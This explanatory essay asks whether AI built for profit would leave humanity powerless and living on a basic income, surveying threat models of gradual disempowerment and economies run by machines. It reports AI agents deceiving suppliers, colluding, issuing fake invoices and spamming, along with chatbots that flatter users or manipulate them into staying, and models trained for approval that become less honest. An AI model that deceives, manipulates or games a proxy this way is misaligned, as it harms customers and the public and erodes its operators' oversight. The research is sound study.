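# Would profit-driven AI developers neglect humanity, and leave people dependent on a basic income?

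## What is the worry, and where did it come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the economically valuable work that people do. Several companies are trying to build it, and most of them answer to investors who expect a return. Some people fear that AGI built for profit would stop serving most of humanity. In their scenario, firms no longer hire people because machines do the work for less, sellers no longer care what ordinary households buy, and governments draw their money from AI companies instead of wage earners. Everyone lives on a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment with no work requirement or means test. Even if the payment is generous, people's work, spending and taxes no longer affect what firms and states do, so they would have nothing to bargain with if it shrank.

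Two separate arguments lead to this scenario, and writers on the subject often slide from one to the other.

### Two arguments with one ending

In the first argument, the AI itself works against people:

1. Companies build AGI mainly to raise revenue, and train it towards whatever raises revenue.
2. Revenue is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people really want, and a capable AI that pursues it hard will acquire or serve aims that harm them.
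3. Competition pushes firms to hand such AI more and more decisions, because firms that hold back lose ground.
4. By the time the harm is plain, people can no longer correct the AI or do without it.

In the second, the AI does as its owners wish, and the trouble is that the owners no longer need anyone else:

5. Companies succeed in making AGI that does what the people running it intend.
6. AGI does nearly all work for less than it costs to employ a person.
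7. Firms and states look after people largely because they need their work, spending and taxes. That need gives people economic leverage, and the leverage goes when the need goes.
8. A small number of owners control the AGI, and no law, vote or scruple makes up for what everyone else has lost.

Either argument can end in a basic income. In the first, companies run by machines produce so much that feeding and housing people costs almost nothing, and contented people do not interfere. In the second, the owners pay for the income as a gift or through a tax they tolerate. Both arguments assume that supporting everyone would be cheap compared with what AGI produces. If that is wrong, the outcome is worse, because people would be asking for something expensive with no leverage to get it.

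The two arguments depend on different assumptions. An AI could do serious harm while most people still had jobs, so the first argument requires human work to lose its value only to explain why anyone would be living on a basic income. The second doesn't require any fault in the technology, but it depends on that loss from the start. It also depends on concentrated ownership, because people who each held a solid stake in the AI companies would be living on their own dividends.

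### Whose goals?

Aligning an AI means getting it to pursue the goals that someone wants it to pursue. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment according to whose goals those are. Direct alignment, or alignment with the operator, means that the AI pursues the goals of the company or person running it, regardless of the effects on anyone else. Social alignment, or alignment with society, means that it pursues the goals of society at large, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are the costs and benefits of a decision that fall on people other than the one deciding.

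One of their examples has two versions, in which the software and the damage are the same. Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network, and it makes them more politically polarised. If Mark is dismayed, alignment with the operator has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal and did not get what he wanted. If he hears about the polarisation and carries on, he has what he wanted, but alignment with society has failed.

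Korinek and Balwit count lost jobs among the externalities. A system that displaces workers without creating enough new work lowers the wages of people who had no part in the decision to install it. But they think society might well choose to accept some job losses in exchange for a system that creates a lot of value.

It is hard to define what a society would choose. Condorcet noticed in 1785 that a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and also C to A. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under a few modest conditions, no method of combining individual preferences reliably avoids this kind of problem unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a partial ranking. In their view, an AI violates alignment with society when it makes a choice that people broadly agree is wrong, but where people are truly divided, the standard does not rank the options. They tentatively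 suggest that nearly everyone would agree it is undesirable to develop a superhuman AI that displaces all human labour without making sure people have the means to survive.

A basic income would meet that minimum, but there is no comparable consensus on whether the loss of influence that comes with it is acceptable. The scenario is hard to argue about partly because it could meet the one standard that most people share, and many of them might still refuse it if asked.

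The two arguments also differ in which failure they involve. The first can involve either, since a company may be horrified by what its revenue-seeking AI does or content with it. The second involves only a failure of alignment with society. If engineers learned to make AI do exactly what its operator intends, they would remove part of the first argument but make a premise of the second true.

### Why firms and states serve people now

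The worry assumes that people are looked after today largely because owners need them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue this at length in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They say that economies and states satisfy human preferences fairly well, but that nothing guarantees it. For example, farmers, shippers, agricultural scientists and baristas, most of them acting in their own interest, maintain a system that delivers coffee to anyone with money, and most people have money because somebody will pay for their work.

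People are useful to firms and states in four ways, beginning with their labour. The usual measure of what that labour earns is the labour share, the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the US share at 52.7% of output in the nonfarm business sector for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest level in a series that begins in 1947. On a broader measure, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter. This puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). At the start of 2025, Kulveit and colleagues described the American share as "remarkably stable" at around 60% for over a century. The definitions differ, so the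 figures can't be directly compared, but the share no longer looks stable.

So far, the decline is relative. Over the year to the third quarter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded a 0.2% rise in hours worked and a 0.7% rise in hourly pay after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.4%. Workers were paid slightly more, but a disproportionate share of the gains from higher output went elsewhere. These totals don't measure how much AI contributed.

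People also matter as customers. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at a fairly stable 70% or so of US GDP, based on 2024 data. FRED's *Personal Consumption Expenditures (PCEC)* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows consumer spending at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, about 6% more than a year earlier before inflation. A firm that wants some of that money has to offer something people will buy. Households spend a good deal more than workers earn, because pensions, benefits, investment income and borrowing already fund a sizeable part of consumer demand.

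A government that relies on taxing wages and purchases has a selfish reason to keep its people healthy, educated and in work. Where there are elections, it also needs their votes.

Unlike work, spending and taxes, votes do not depend on a person being useful. A pensioner's vote counts as much as a surgeon's. The vote could in principle survive even if the other three lost their force, which is why much of the later disagreement is about the vote. The pessimists doubt that it would survive alone. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. They add that even the worst regimes in history needed people to keep them running, which gave those people some influence and tended to bring down regimes that could not meet their basic needs. If machines did that work, the state would no longer face this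 limit.

Some of this influence is deliberate, as when people strike, boycott a company or vote. Kulveit and colleagues think the larger part goes unnoticed and comes from what people happen to buy and the judgement they use in their jobs. Much of people's influence outside work also depends on having a job, because wages fund a large part of their spending and taxes. A person who loses a job to a machine therefore also loses some influence as a customer and taxpayer.

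### From the battery factory to the basic income

The idea of an economy that carries on without people developed on blogs. *Ascended Economy?* (2016), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the human race, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a very big yacht, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. Alexander then removes these people one by one. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots build them, software runs the business, and an automated fund owns it. The batteries end up in trucks that haul raw materials between other automated companies. Each replacement makes sense for profit, but the resulting economy, despite showing every sign of growth, is of no use to anyone.

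Alexander raised the best objection himself. Companies exist because somebody pays them, and both the payments and the ownership of shares should eventually trace back to a human being. He could picture a closed loop in which one firm turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel, each selling to the other forever, but he could not see why anyone would finance it. It would have to come about by accident, perhaps at the end of a long chain of firms in which each served the next one imperfectly. He also imagined something close to a basic income, with governments or charities giving each citizen a few shares in the automated economy. He thought this would be a really good outcome for a while, but he worried about the longer term. Companies already look for loopholes in the rules, and once software smarter than the regulators runs them, the political problem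 of regulating business becomes the scientific problem of aligning AI. Even so, he did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would arrive too abruptly for such an economy to develop.

Competition plays a larger part in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch tells the story of a "production web", in which software that advises managers gradually replaces them, and companies that decline to use it fall behind. The most automated firms start trading mainly with each other, replace their staff, who get very generous retirement packages, and sell people large quantities of cheap goods. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Antitrust policy is little help because it is designed to prevent harm to consumers,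 and consumers are getting bargains. Eventually the web uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines can do without.

Critch then retells the story with the details changed. In one variant, automation reaches the engineers before the managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, and countries with looser rules boom until the strict ones give way. The ending stays the same, which Critch takes to show that correcting any single company or AI system would not be enough. One weakness of the story is that its companies pursue objectives nobody chose, left over from the way their software was trained. Software that faithfully served its shareholders would presumably have warned them and changed course some time before the oxygen ran low. As told, the production web therefore mainly illustrates the first argument, although its cheap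 goods and retirement packages resemble the comfortable dependence of the second.

An early statement of the second argument is *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. Its author complained that people there worried about getting AI to do what its creator intends but seldom asked what would happen if they succeeded. For-profit companies were doing much of the leading work, and social media firms had already made money from a large share of human attention at the expense of their users' relationships and mental health. OpenAI and Anthropic looked somewhat better. OpenAI at that time limited investors' returns to 100 times their initial stake, but had not specified who would get the wealth beyond that limit. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh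 a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns, but the author could find no public copy of its charter.

The post then argues that the outlook would hardly improve without the profit motive. If AGI reached the public in stages, the first people to get it would use it to make themselves more intelligent and perhaps immortal. They would then gather resources, above all compute (the computing capacity needed to train and run AI), which would put them even further ahead. The best result the author could foresee was a benevolent dictatorship. A struggle between several such people seemed more likely, and such struggles favor whoever will do anything to win. Korinek and Balwit had already described a related danger in 2022, in which an operator who sincerely wants what is good for everyone becomes a dictator once his idea of it differs from theirs.

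In a reply to the post, one commenter expected most people to live in material abundance on "some UBI-ish scheme", but with no control over anything beyond it. Providing the scheme would cost whoever ran the AI almost nothing, the commenter reasoned, and only a sadist would refuse. Others disagreed. One pointed out that some billionaires, such as Bill Gates, seem sincere about using their money to help people, and suspected that power mostly frees people to do what they were already inclined to do. Another guessed that making AI good for one person and making it good for humanity are the same technical problem, so the institutions around an AGI project would determine whether it benefits one person or everyone. This was all armchair reasoning. The post's author disclaimed any professional expertise and the readers offered hunches, but together they anticipated the later debate fairly well.

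Between 2024 and 2026, writers developed the worry mainly in longer essays and papers. Later writers most need to answer two of these: Luke Drago's *The Intelligence Curse*, about the incentives of the powerful once AI can replace people, and *Gradual Disempowerment*, which extends the worry from the economy to culture and the state. The first argument also has popular versions. A. Nobody's *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction* argues that competition for profit will inevitably strip out safety measures, that AGI will inevitably escape control, and that even a benevolent AGI would have to destroy or enslave humanity to protect itself. The first step is plausible, since a company that spends heavily on safeguards may well lose ground to one that does not. After that, the essay treats every pressure as a certainty, which goes well beyond what Alexander or Critch claimed.

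### The main replies

Critics of the worry reject different premises. Some say customers would abandon AI that worked against them, so companies seeking revenue have good reason not to build it. Others trust the developers, several of which have charters or ownership structures meant to hold them to a public purpose. Many economists doubt that human work would lose its value, because people could move to tasks that AI does relatively badly or to jobs where customers want a human being. Some critics argue that companies cannot sell to people without incomes, and so have a stake in keeping them solvent. Others expect that AGI would make countries rich enough to support everyone well, and that voters would insist on it. Supporters of regulation point out that societies have long used bans, mandates and taxes to deal with externalities, and could use them on AI companies too.

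## Does optimising AI for revenue turn it against people?

The argument that AI itself will work against people depends on the gap between a proxy, such as clicks, ratings or sales, and what people really want. A proxy usually rises when users are better off. Harm becomes more likely when a capable system optimises the proxy and pushes it much further than anyone has before.

### How a useful target becomes a harmful one

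In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out conditions under which this is bound to happen. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world but gives a robot a target that includes only some of them. All the features draw on limited resources, so raising one eventually lowers another.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Because well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement quality. The model represents the limits on users' attention and screen space with a rule that the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100.

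Suppose the site starts with 1 point each for revenue and engagement quality, and 7 each for diversity and well-being. The system then shifts resources towards its target:

| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | System's target | Total value to designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Overshoot | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
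| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, the system does what the designers hoped, raising the total from 16 to 20, the most the limit allows. After that, each gain on the target comes with a larger loss elsewhere, and by the end the system is giving up 2 points of diversity and well-being for an extra 0.14 on its own score. Anyone watching only the target would see it rise throughout. If the designers had asked for revenue alone, the site would have ended up with 10 points of revenue and nothing else.

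In this example the damage stops when diversity and well-being reach zero, but the theorem also covers cases in which they could fall much further. It states that a robot pursuing any fixed, incomplete target, by any method, will eventually push the person's overall well-being below any given level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, the feasible states that are worth at least some amount *u* must form a closed and bounded set, for every *u*.) This is typically true because of diminishing returns. The more revenue the site already has, the less another dollar is worth compared with what is used up to earn it. Second, some feature that the target leaves out must be able to get bad enough to push overall well-being that low.

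Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work. If the robot can hold everything outside its target constant, any gain on the target is a real gain, though it is hard to protect many things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can revise the target at regular intervals to favour whatever matters most at the time. This requires a robot that doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up, and doesn't interfere with the revisions.

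The second remedy is roughly how companies already work, since they change their metrics all the time. But in the model, whoever revises the target wants the total to be high. A company that earns only the ad revenue may have no reason to stop at 20. The model also makes business look worse than it is, because it links revenue and the things users value only through competition for resources. In practice, a company that makes its users miserable may lose them, and the revenue with them. The theorem therefore explains how harm could come about, but finding out whether it does requires experiments.

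### Training models to win customers

El and Zou (2025) ran the most direct experiment on this question so far, in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama (about 8 billion parameters each), to write sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

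The customers, voters and readers were simulated. For each item, the model wrote competing messages, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged them while playing 20 people with different biographies. Each simulated person wrote their thoughts and picked a favourite. With rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model on the message most of the audience preferred and discarded the other. With text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's written thoughts, so that it could learn which parts of a message had worked.

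They then had a stronger model, GPT-4o, look for five kinds of harmful content. These are the percentages of messages in which it found them:

| Harmful content | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
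| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Nearly every measure of harmful behaviour rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. The exception is Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% after training with text feedback, while the posts became slightly more popular.

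The models became a little less honest but stayed mostly honest, and the relative increases look large because the starting rates were low. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57%, from about 9 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The most striking figure in the abstract, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is a change from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. Small percentages can still matter at scale, since a firm sending a million pitches would send about 5,000 more misleading ones.

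The abstract also pairs figures that don't belong together. It sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both come from Llama, but the sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, and the deception figure comes from text feedback. For elections, the gain in votes is Llama's and the increases in disinformation and populism are Qwen's. (The "gains" are percentage points above an even split in head-to-head contests with the untrained model.)

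This matters because the paper presents the results as a tradeoff in which a model becomes less honest but wins more customers. In sales, Qwen seems to have gained almost nothing from the extra misrepresentation, since after rejection fine-tuning it beat its untrained version by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biography. The trained models won by at least as large a margin on average, but the harms were less consistent. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, by an average of 18% and 19%, while election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. With this audience, Qwen trained on text feedback learned to sell better without misrepresenting more. It won almost 58% of its sales contests, and its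 rate of misrepresentation stayed at about 1.2%.

They also tested one of the trained models on people, who compared pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained on text feedback. In 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), people said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy. That is very close to the simulated result, and is good evidence that the persuasive skill carries over to real people. Only 2.6% of that model's pitches contained false claims, so we can't tell from this test whether such claims persuaded people.

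The design leaves out most of what normally makes lying risky. No customer received the watch case, so none could discover that it wasn't silicone and ask for a refund. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. The models were also much smaller than those that leading companies sell. Readers who regard populism as legitimate politics will discount the largest shift in the table. The results still support a modest but important conclusion: training for approval alone can make models less honest without anyone intending it, and instructing them to be truthful doesn't reliably prevent this.

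### When users like what is bad for them

OpenAI ran into a similar problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company trains its models by rating their answers on several measures, including correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main measure, which had been limiting flattery.

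Before the release, the new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and relied on the users' response. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, recognised the problem by Sunday, and began a full withdrawal on Monday.

Thumbs-up ratings are the sort of measure a business that depends on satisfied users would choose, though they are not revenue and OpenAI doesn't describe the change as an attempt to make money. The result was what the theory predicts. As the theory also recommends, the people in charge saw that the target no longer matched what they wanted and changed it within days.

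They could do this because the fault was obvious and embarrassing. A model that made people slightly more dependent on it each month might have passed the same tests and attracted no complaints. OpenAI's own diagnosis is consistent with this. In a passage quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

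Companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, depend even more heavily on users coming back. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested how apps including PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play human users who chatted with the apps and then said goodbye. They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. Some replies implied that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot, and others pressed the user to answer one more question.

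An app that earns more from longer conversations has an obvious motive to make its chatbot delay goodbyes. But transcripts can't show whether the company trained the chatbot to do this or whether the model picked up clinginess from romantic fiction. The difference matters less if the company then measures how long people stay and keeps whatever makes them stay longer.

### Advertising inside the answer

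With advertising, someone other than the user pays for the answer. Advertising in AI products is new but growing quickly. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google added ads to its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026, where they reportedly brought in about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

*Just Ask for a Table* builds on an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who gave 23 leading models a mild instruction to favour a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended it. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four short prompts that users could add to counter this. The most effective prompt cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero on two OpenAI models. So the models were able to give an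 unbiased comparison when users asked for one, but most people booking a flight won't know that they need to ask.

*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft both say ads should stay separate from ordinary answers and not influence them. If they keep to that, the sponsored flight is a warning about something they don't do. Labels alone may protect users less than this separation, because users can overlook a sponsored recommendation in a chatbot's reply even when it is disclosed.

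Some researchers are already working on ads that fit more closely into the text. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) aims to place ads where they suit the conversation and disrupt it less, while approximately maximising "social welfare", which it defines as the advertisers' gains plus the platform's. This measure leaves out the gains and losses of the person having the conversation, an important omission that makes it a real instance of the website example.

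Advertising also pays for things that users want, so they don't automatically gain from fewer ads. In the economic model in *Monetizing Intelligence*, a limit on ads makes answers less cluttered but also reduces what a platform can earn by offering a better product, so the platform redesigns what it sells. And an AI that recommends the expensive flight is following its operator's instructions, so it is misaligned with society rather than with its operator.

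### Telling a model to make money

Those models needed only an instruction, not training, to push the sponsored flight. An instruction applies only while it is there, and another instruction may cancel it, whereas training changes the model itself, and the change may carry over to other tasks. If revenue-seeking AI acquires aims that harm people, it will probably do so through training, though instructions can make it serve such aims without acquiring them.

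Most of the evidence on the strongest models concerns what they do when instructed to make money. Much of it comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. In its best-known test, a model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. When the test was new, models struggled to run the business at all. In one run described in *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as though its stock had arrived when it hadn't, failed to fill the machine, and eventually sent formal notices that the business had closed because of a "complete system failure".

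Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that by September 2026, GPT-6 Sol was finishing the simulated year with an average of $14,428. None of the three models fixed prices with competitors, but all three deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments.

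Conduct has varied from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely dropped its predecessors' deceptive tactics, though it still joined some price cartels. It also earned less than they had. Its successor in these tests, Claude Fable 5, undid some of the improvement. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate his prices.

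The results don't consistently show that honesty costs money. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics against a model that lied to suppliers and denied customers refunds. The article relies on a post by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and is not a neutral judge of its products.

A larger study, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026), analysed 2,583 emails between competing vending businesses run by 13 models. The agents' instructions were to run their businesses profitably, and did not mention honesty. The researchers classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. Misaligned emails appeared in all 20 simulations.

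About two thirds of them were false claims, many about payments the agent said it had made. The agents could have checked all of these payment claims against their bank records, and in 73% of cases they had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. It is hard to tell whether they were lying. Where summaries of the agents' reasoning were available, the reasoning confirmed a bad intention in only 15% of the flagged emails, mostly to collude. For false claims, the main classifier found no such confirmation in 131 cases. But for 69 emails that looked innocent, the reasoning showed that the agent was knowingly misrepresenting something. Summaries leave things out, so both counts may be too low.

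If the profit motive were the main cause, agents should be more dishonest when profits are under threat, but Li and colleagues found no clear link between dishonesty and falling revenue. Agents with little stock did send more misaligned emails, as did agents that had recently received one. Models that earned more weren't consistently better or worse behaved. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) found that losses changed which tools AI-run firms used, often for the worse, but its experiments gave the struggling firms harmful options such as dark web activities. The two findings are compatible, since financial trouble may have little effect by itself but a considerable effect when harmful options are available.

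A further result suggests that operators have more control than these episodes imply. In a pricing experiment in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), agents told to maximise profit kept prices competitive and made essentially no excess profit when one extra line in their instructions told them to avoid collusion. An operator who leaves out that line is therefore making a choice. El and Zou's models, however, became less truthful despite being told to be truthful. The tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, but we would expect this difference if training for a commercial target were harder to counteract than a commercial instruction.

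Simulated suppliers are easy to cheat, but cheating has worked less well in the real world. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment that gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to "make as much money as possible". Over 72 hours, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. Email providers blocked Qwen, one of Grok's targets complained in public, the experimenters voided the invoices, and total revenue was zero.

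Andon Labs then ran a stricter version and published the results in December 2026. The rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Three of the strongest public models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. All 15 lost money, including Santa Picked Up, which made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs, which made two and lost $503 (Andon Labs, *Make Me a Million-Bench*). GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with no sales and an average loss of $89. Three days is a short time to judge any business, but so far the fraud in these tests is more of a nuisance than a way to get rich.

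### Would a growth economy produce growth-seeking AI?

Some economists trace the problem to the economy as a whole rather than to any one company's choice of target. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that an economy devoted to endless growth isn't aligned with human well-being, and that AI developed within it is unlikely to be aligned either. By building AGI in such an economy, they write, "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". A superintelligent AI with that goal might treat people as resources for its own expansion.

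An economy that pursues growth doesn't necessarily produce AI that pursues growth. Such economies also produce dishwashers and pacemakers, neither of which seeks growth. Unlike a dishwasher, an AI system can acquire something like a goal through training, but that goal depends on what its developers reward, which the economy affects only indirectly. For the economy to produce a growth-seeking AI, growth would have to favour companies that train on commercial measures, the training would have to give the model a lasting drive, and that drive would have to broaden from pleasing customers into expanding without limit.

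The early steps are plausible. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings shows how readily a company adopts a measure of popularity, and El and Zou's results show that training on popularity can change a model's conduct. But their models learned to write more appealing copy, which is very different from trying to make a company grow. The agents that did pursue money were following instructions, and they did not always try hard. When Bottleneck Labs told its seven models to make as much as possible, almost all spent most of the three days idle, one for more than 40 hours in a row. Nothing in these experiments suggests that training had accidentally taught a model to seek growth.

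*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the flawed targets given to AI with employment contracts, which can't spell out everything an employer wants or forbids. Human workers fill in much of the rest because they know which actions their community regards as wrong and take that into account. A salesman on commission usually knows not to send invoices for work nobody did, even if his contract doesn't mention it. On this view, growth-seeking firms can get decent behaviour from people even when their incentives are badly written, and the difficult part is building AI that learns and follows the same unwritten rules. The comparison also supports some of O'Neill and colleagues' concern, because the same sales target becomes more dangerous if a firm replaces its staff with AI that lacks this restraint.

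Their remedies are more convincing than the claim that inspired them. The main one is to replace maximising with "satisficing", which means reaching an adequate level on several measures without pushing any to the extreme. They would take the measures from Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a framework that sets minimum standards for things such as health and education, and limits on environmental damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would then not apply, because it covers only systems that keep maximising. In the website example, a system told to stop at 5 points of revenue and 5 of engagement quality would have no reason to go on to 7. Someone would still have to choose the levels, and a company that chose low ones for itself might fall behind a rival that didn't.

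O'Neill and colleagues would also cap the energy or computing power that AI may use, and favour specialised AI tools over agents that make decisions for people. Both measures would limit how far and how fast a badly chosen target could do damage. They also propose turning the main AI laboratories into non-profits with collective ownership, or bringing development under national or international control. Either change would weaken the commercial motive for choosing a bad target, but a non-profit that judged its chatbot by users' ratings could have released the same flattering update.

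For people who lose their jobs, they list a basic income among the possible policies but prefer a job guarantee, which would use the gains from AI to pay for work such as teaching, environmental restoration and mental health support. They worry that a basic income would provide security but leave a "meaning vacuum". A job guarantee addresses job loss rather than the AI's goals, and a guaranteed job that the economy doesn't need gives a worker little more leverage than a basic income would.

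### When honesty sells

Revenue can also reward AI that is honest and useful. People pay for software that works, and a business that relies on an AI agent to handle its accounts wants the figures to be right. Several of the results above support this. Llama's posts became more popular as their disinformation fell, Qwen sold better to one audience without misrepresenting more, and the fake invoices brought in no money. Revenue also pays for the research that makes models more accurate.

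The reply is strongest where the person who pays can judge the result and go elsewhere. A programmer, for example, soon finds out if code doesn't run. The reply is weaker where users can't see what the model left out, such as a cheaper flight, and weaker still where the harm falls on someone else. A campaign that wins votes with invented claims satisfies the candidate who paid for it, even though it misleads voters. How much business a company loses in such cases depends on who notices the harm and whether they can leave.

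Flattery poses another problem for the reply, because customers notice it and like it. The users who tried OpenAI's update preferred it, and the objections came from a few expert testers whose impressions the company couldn't quantify. A firm guided only by what its customers rewarded would have kept the update.

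## Do markets punish AI that works against people?

A company that sells AI that harms people may lose customers, including businesses that need reliable work. A court can also make the company pay when someone gets hurt, and an insurer will charge more to cover a company it expects to lose in court. An AI that works on something other than its job also wastes computing capacity that its owner has paid for. If these costs are high enough, a company that cares only about revenue will fix a harmful AI without any regulator asking, much as OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o.

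### When an AI wastes its owner's money

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) uses an economic model to test whether the cost of wasted capacity would keep AI aligned. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

In the model, each firm owns an amount *A* of AI capacity and hands it over to an AI agent. The agent puts an amount *a* into useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to a task that the owner never authorised, such as passing a performance test without producing the software the owner wanted. The owner then hires workers to combine with the useful part. The owner knows the agent's objective but can't control how it uses the capacity. The agent chooses *b* to maximise:

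*J* = *m*(*X*) · Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*)

Π is the firm's profit, which depends on the capacity left for useful work. The proxy score, *f*(*b*), rises with diversion, but each extra unit adds less. *X* is the total capacity that agents divert across all firms, and *m*(*X*) is the share of profits that people can expect to keep. That share falls as *X* rises, because diversion makes a shared disaster more likely, such as an agent damaging systems that many firms use. The chance of a disaster is *q* = 1 − e^(−*ξX*), where *ξ* measures how dangerous diversion is. If a disaster leaves people with a fraction *ρ* of their income, then *m* = 1 − *q* + *ρq*.

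An agent that diverts some of its capacity stops at the point where one more unit would be worth the same to it in either use:

*m*(*X*) · Π*ₐ* = *ψ* / (*b*₀ + *b*)

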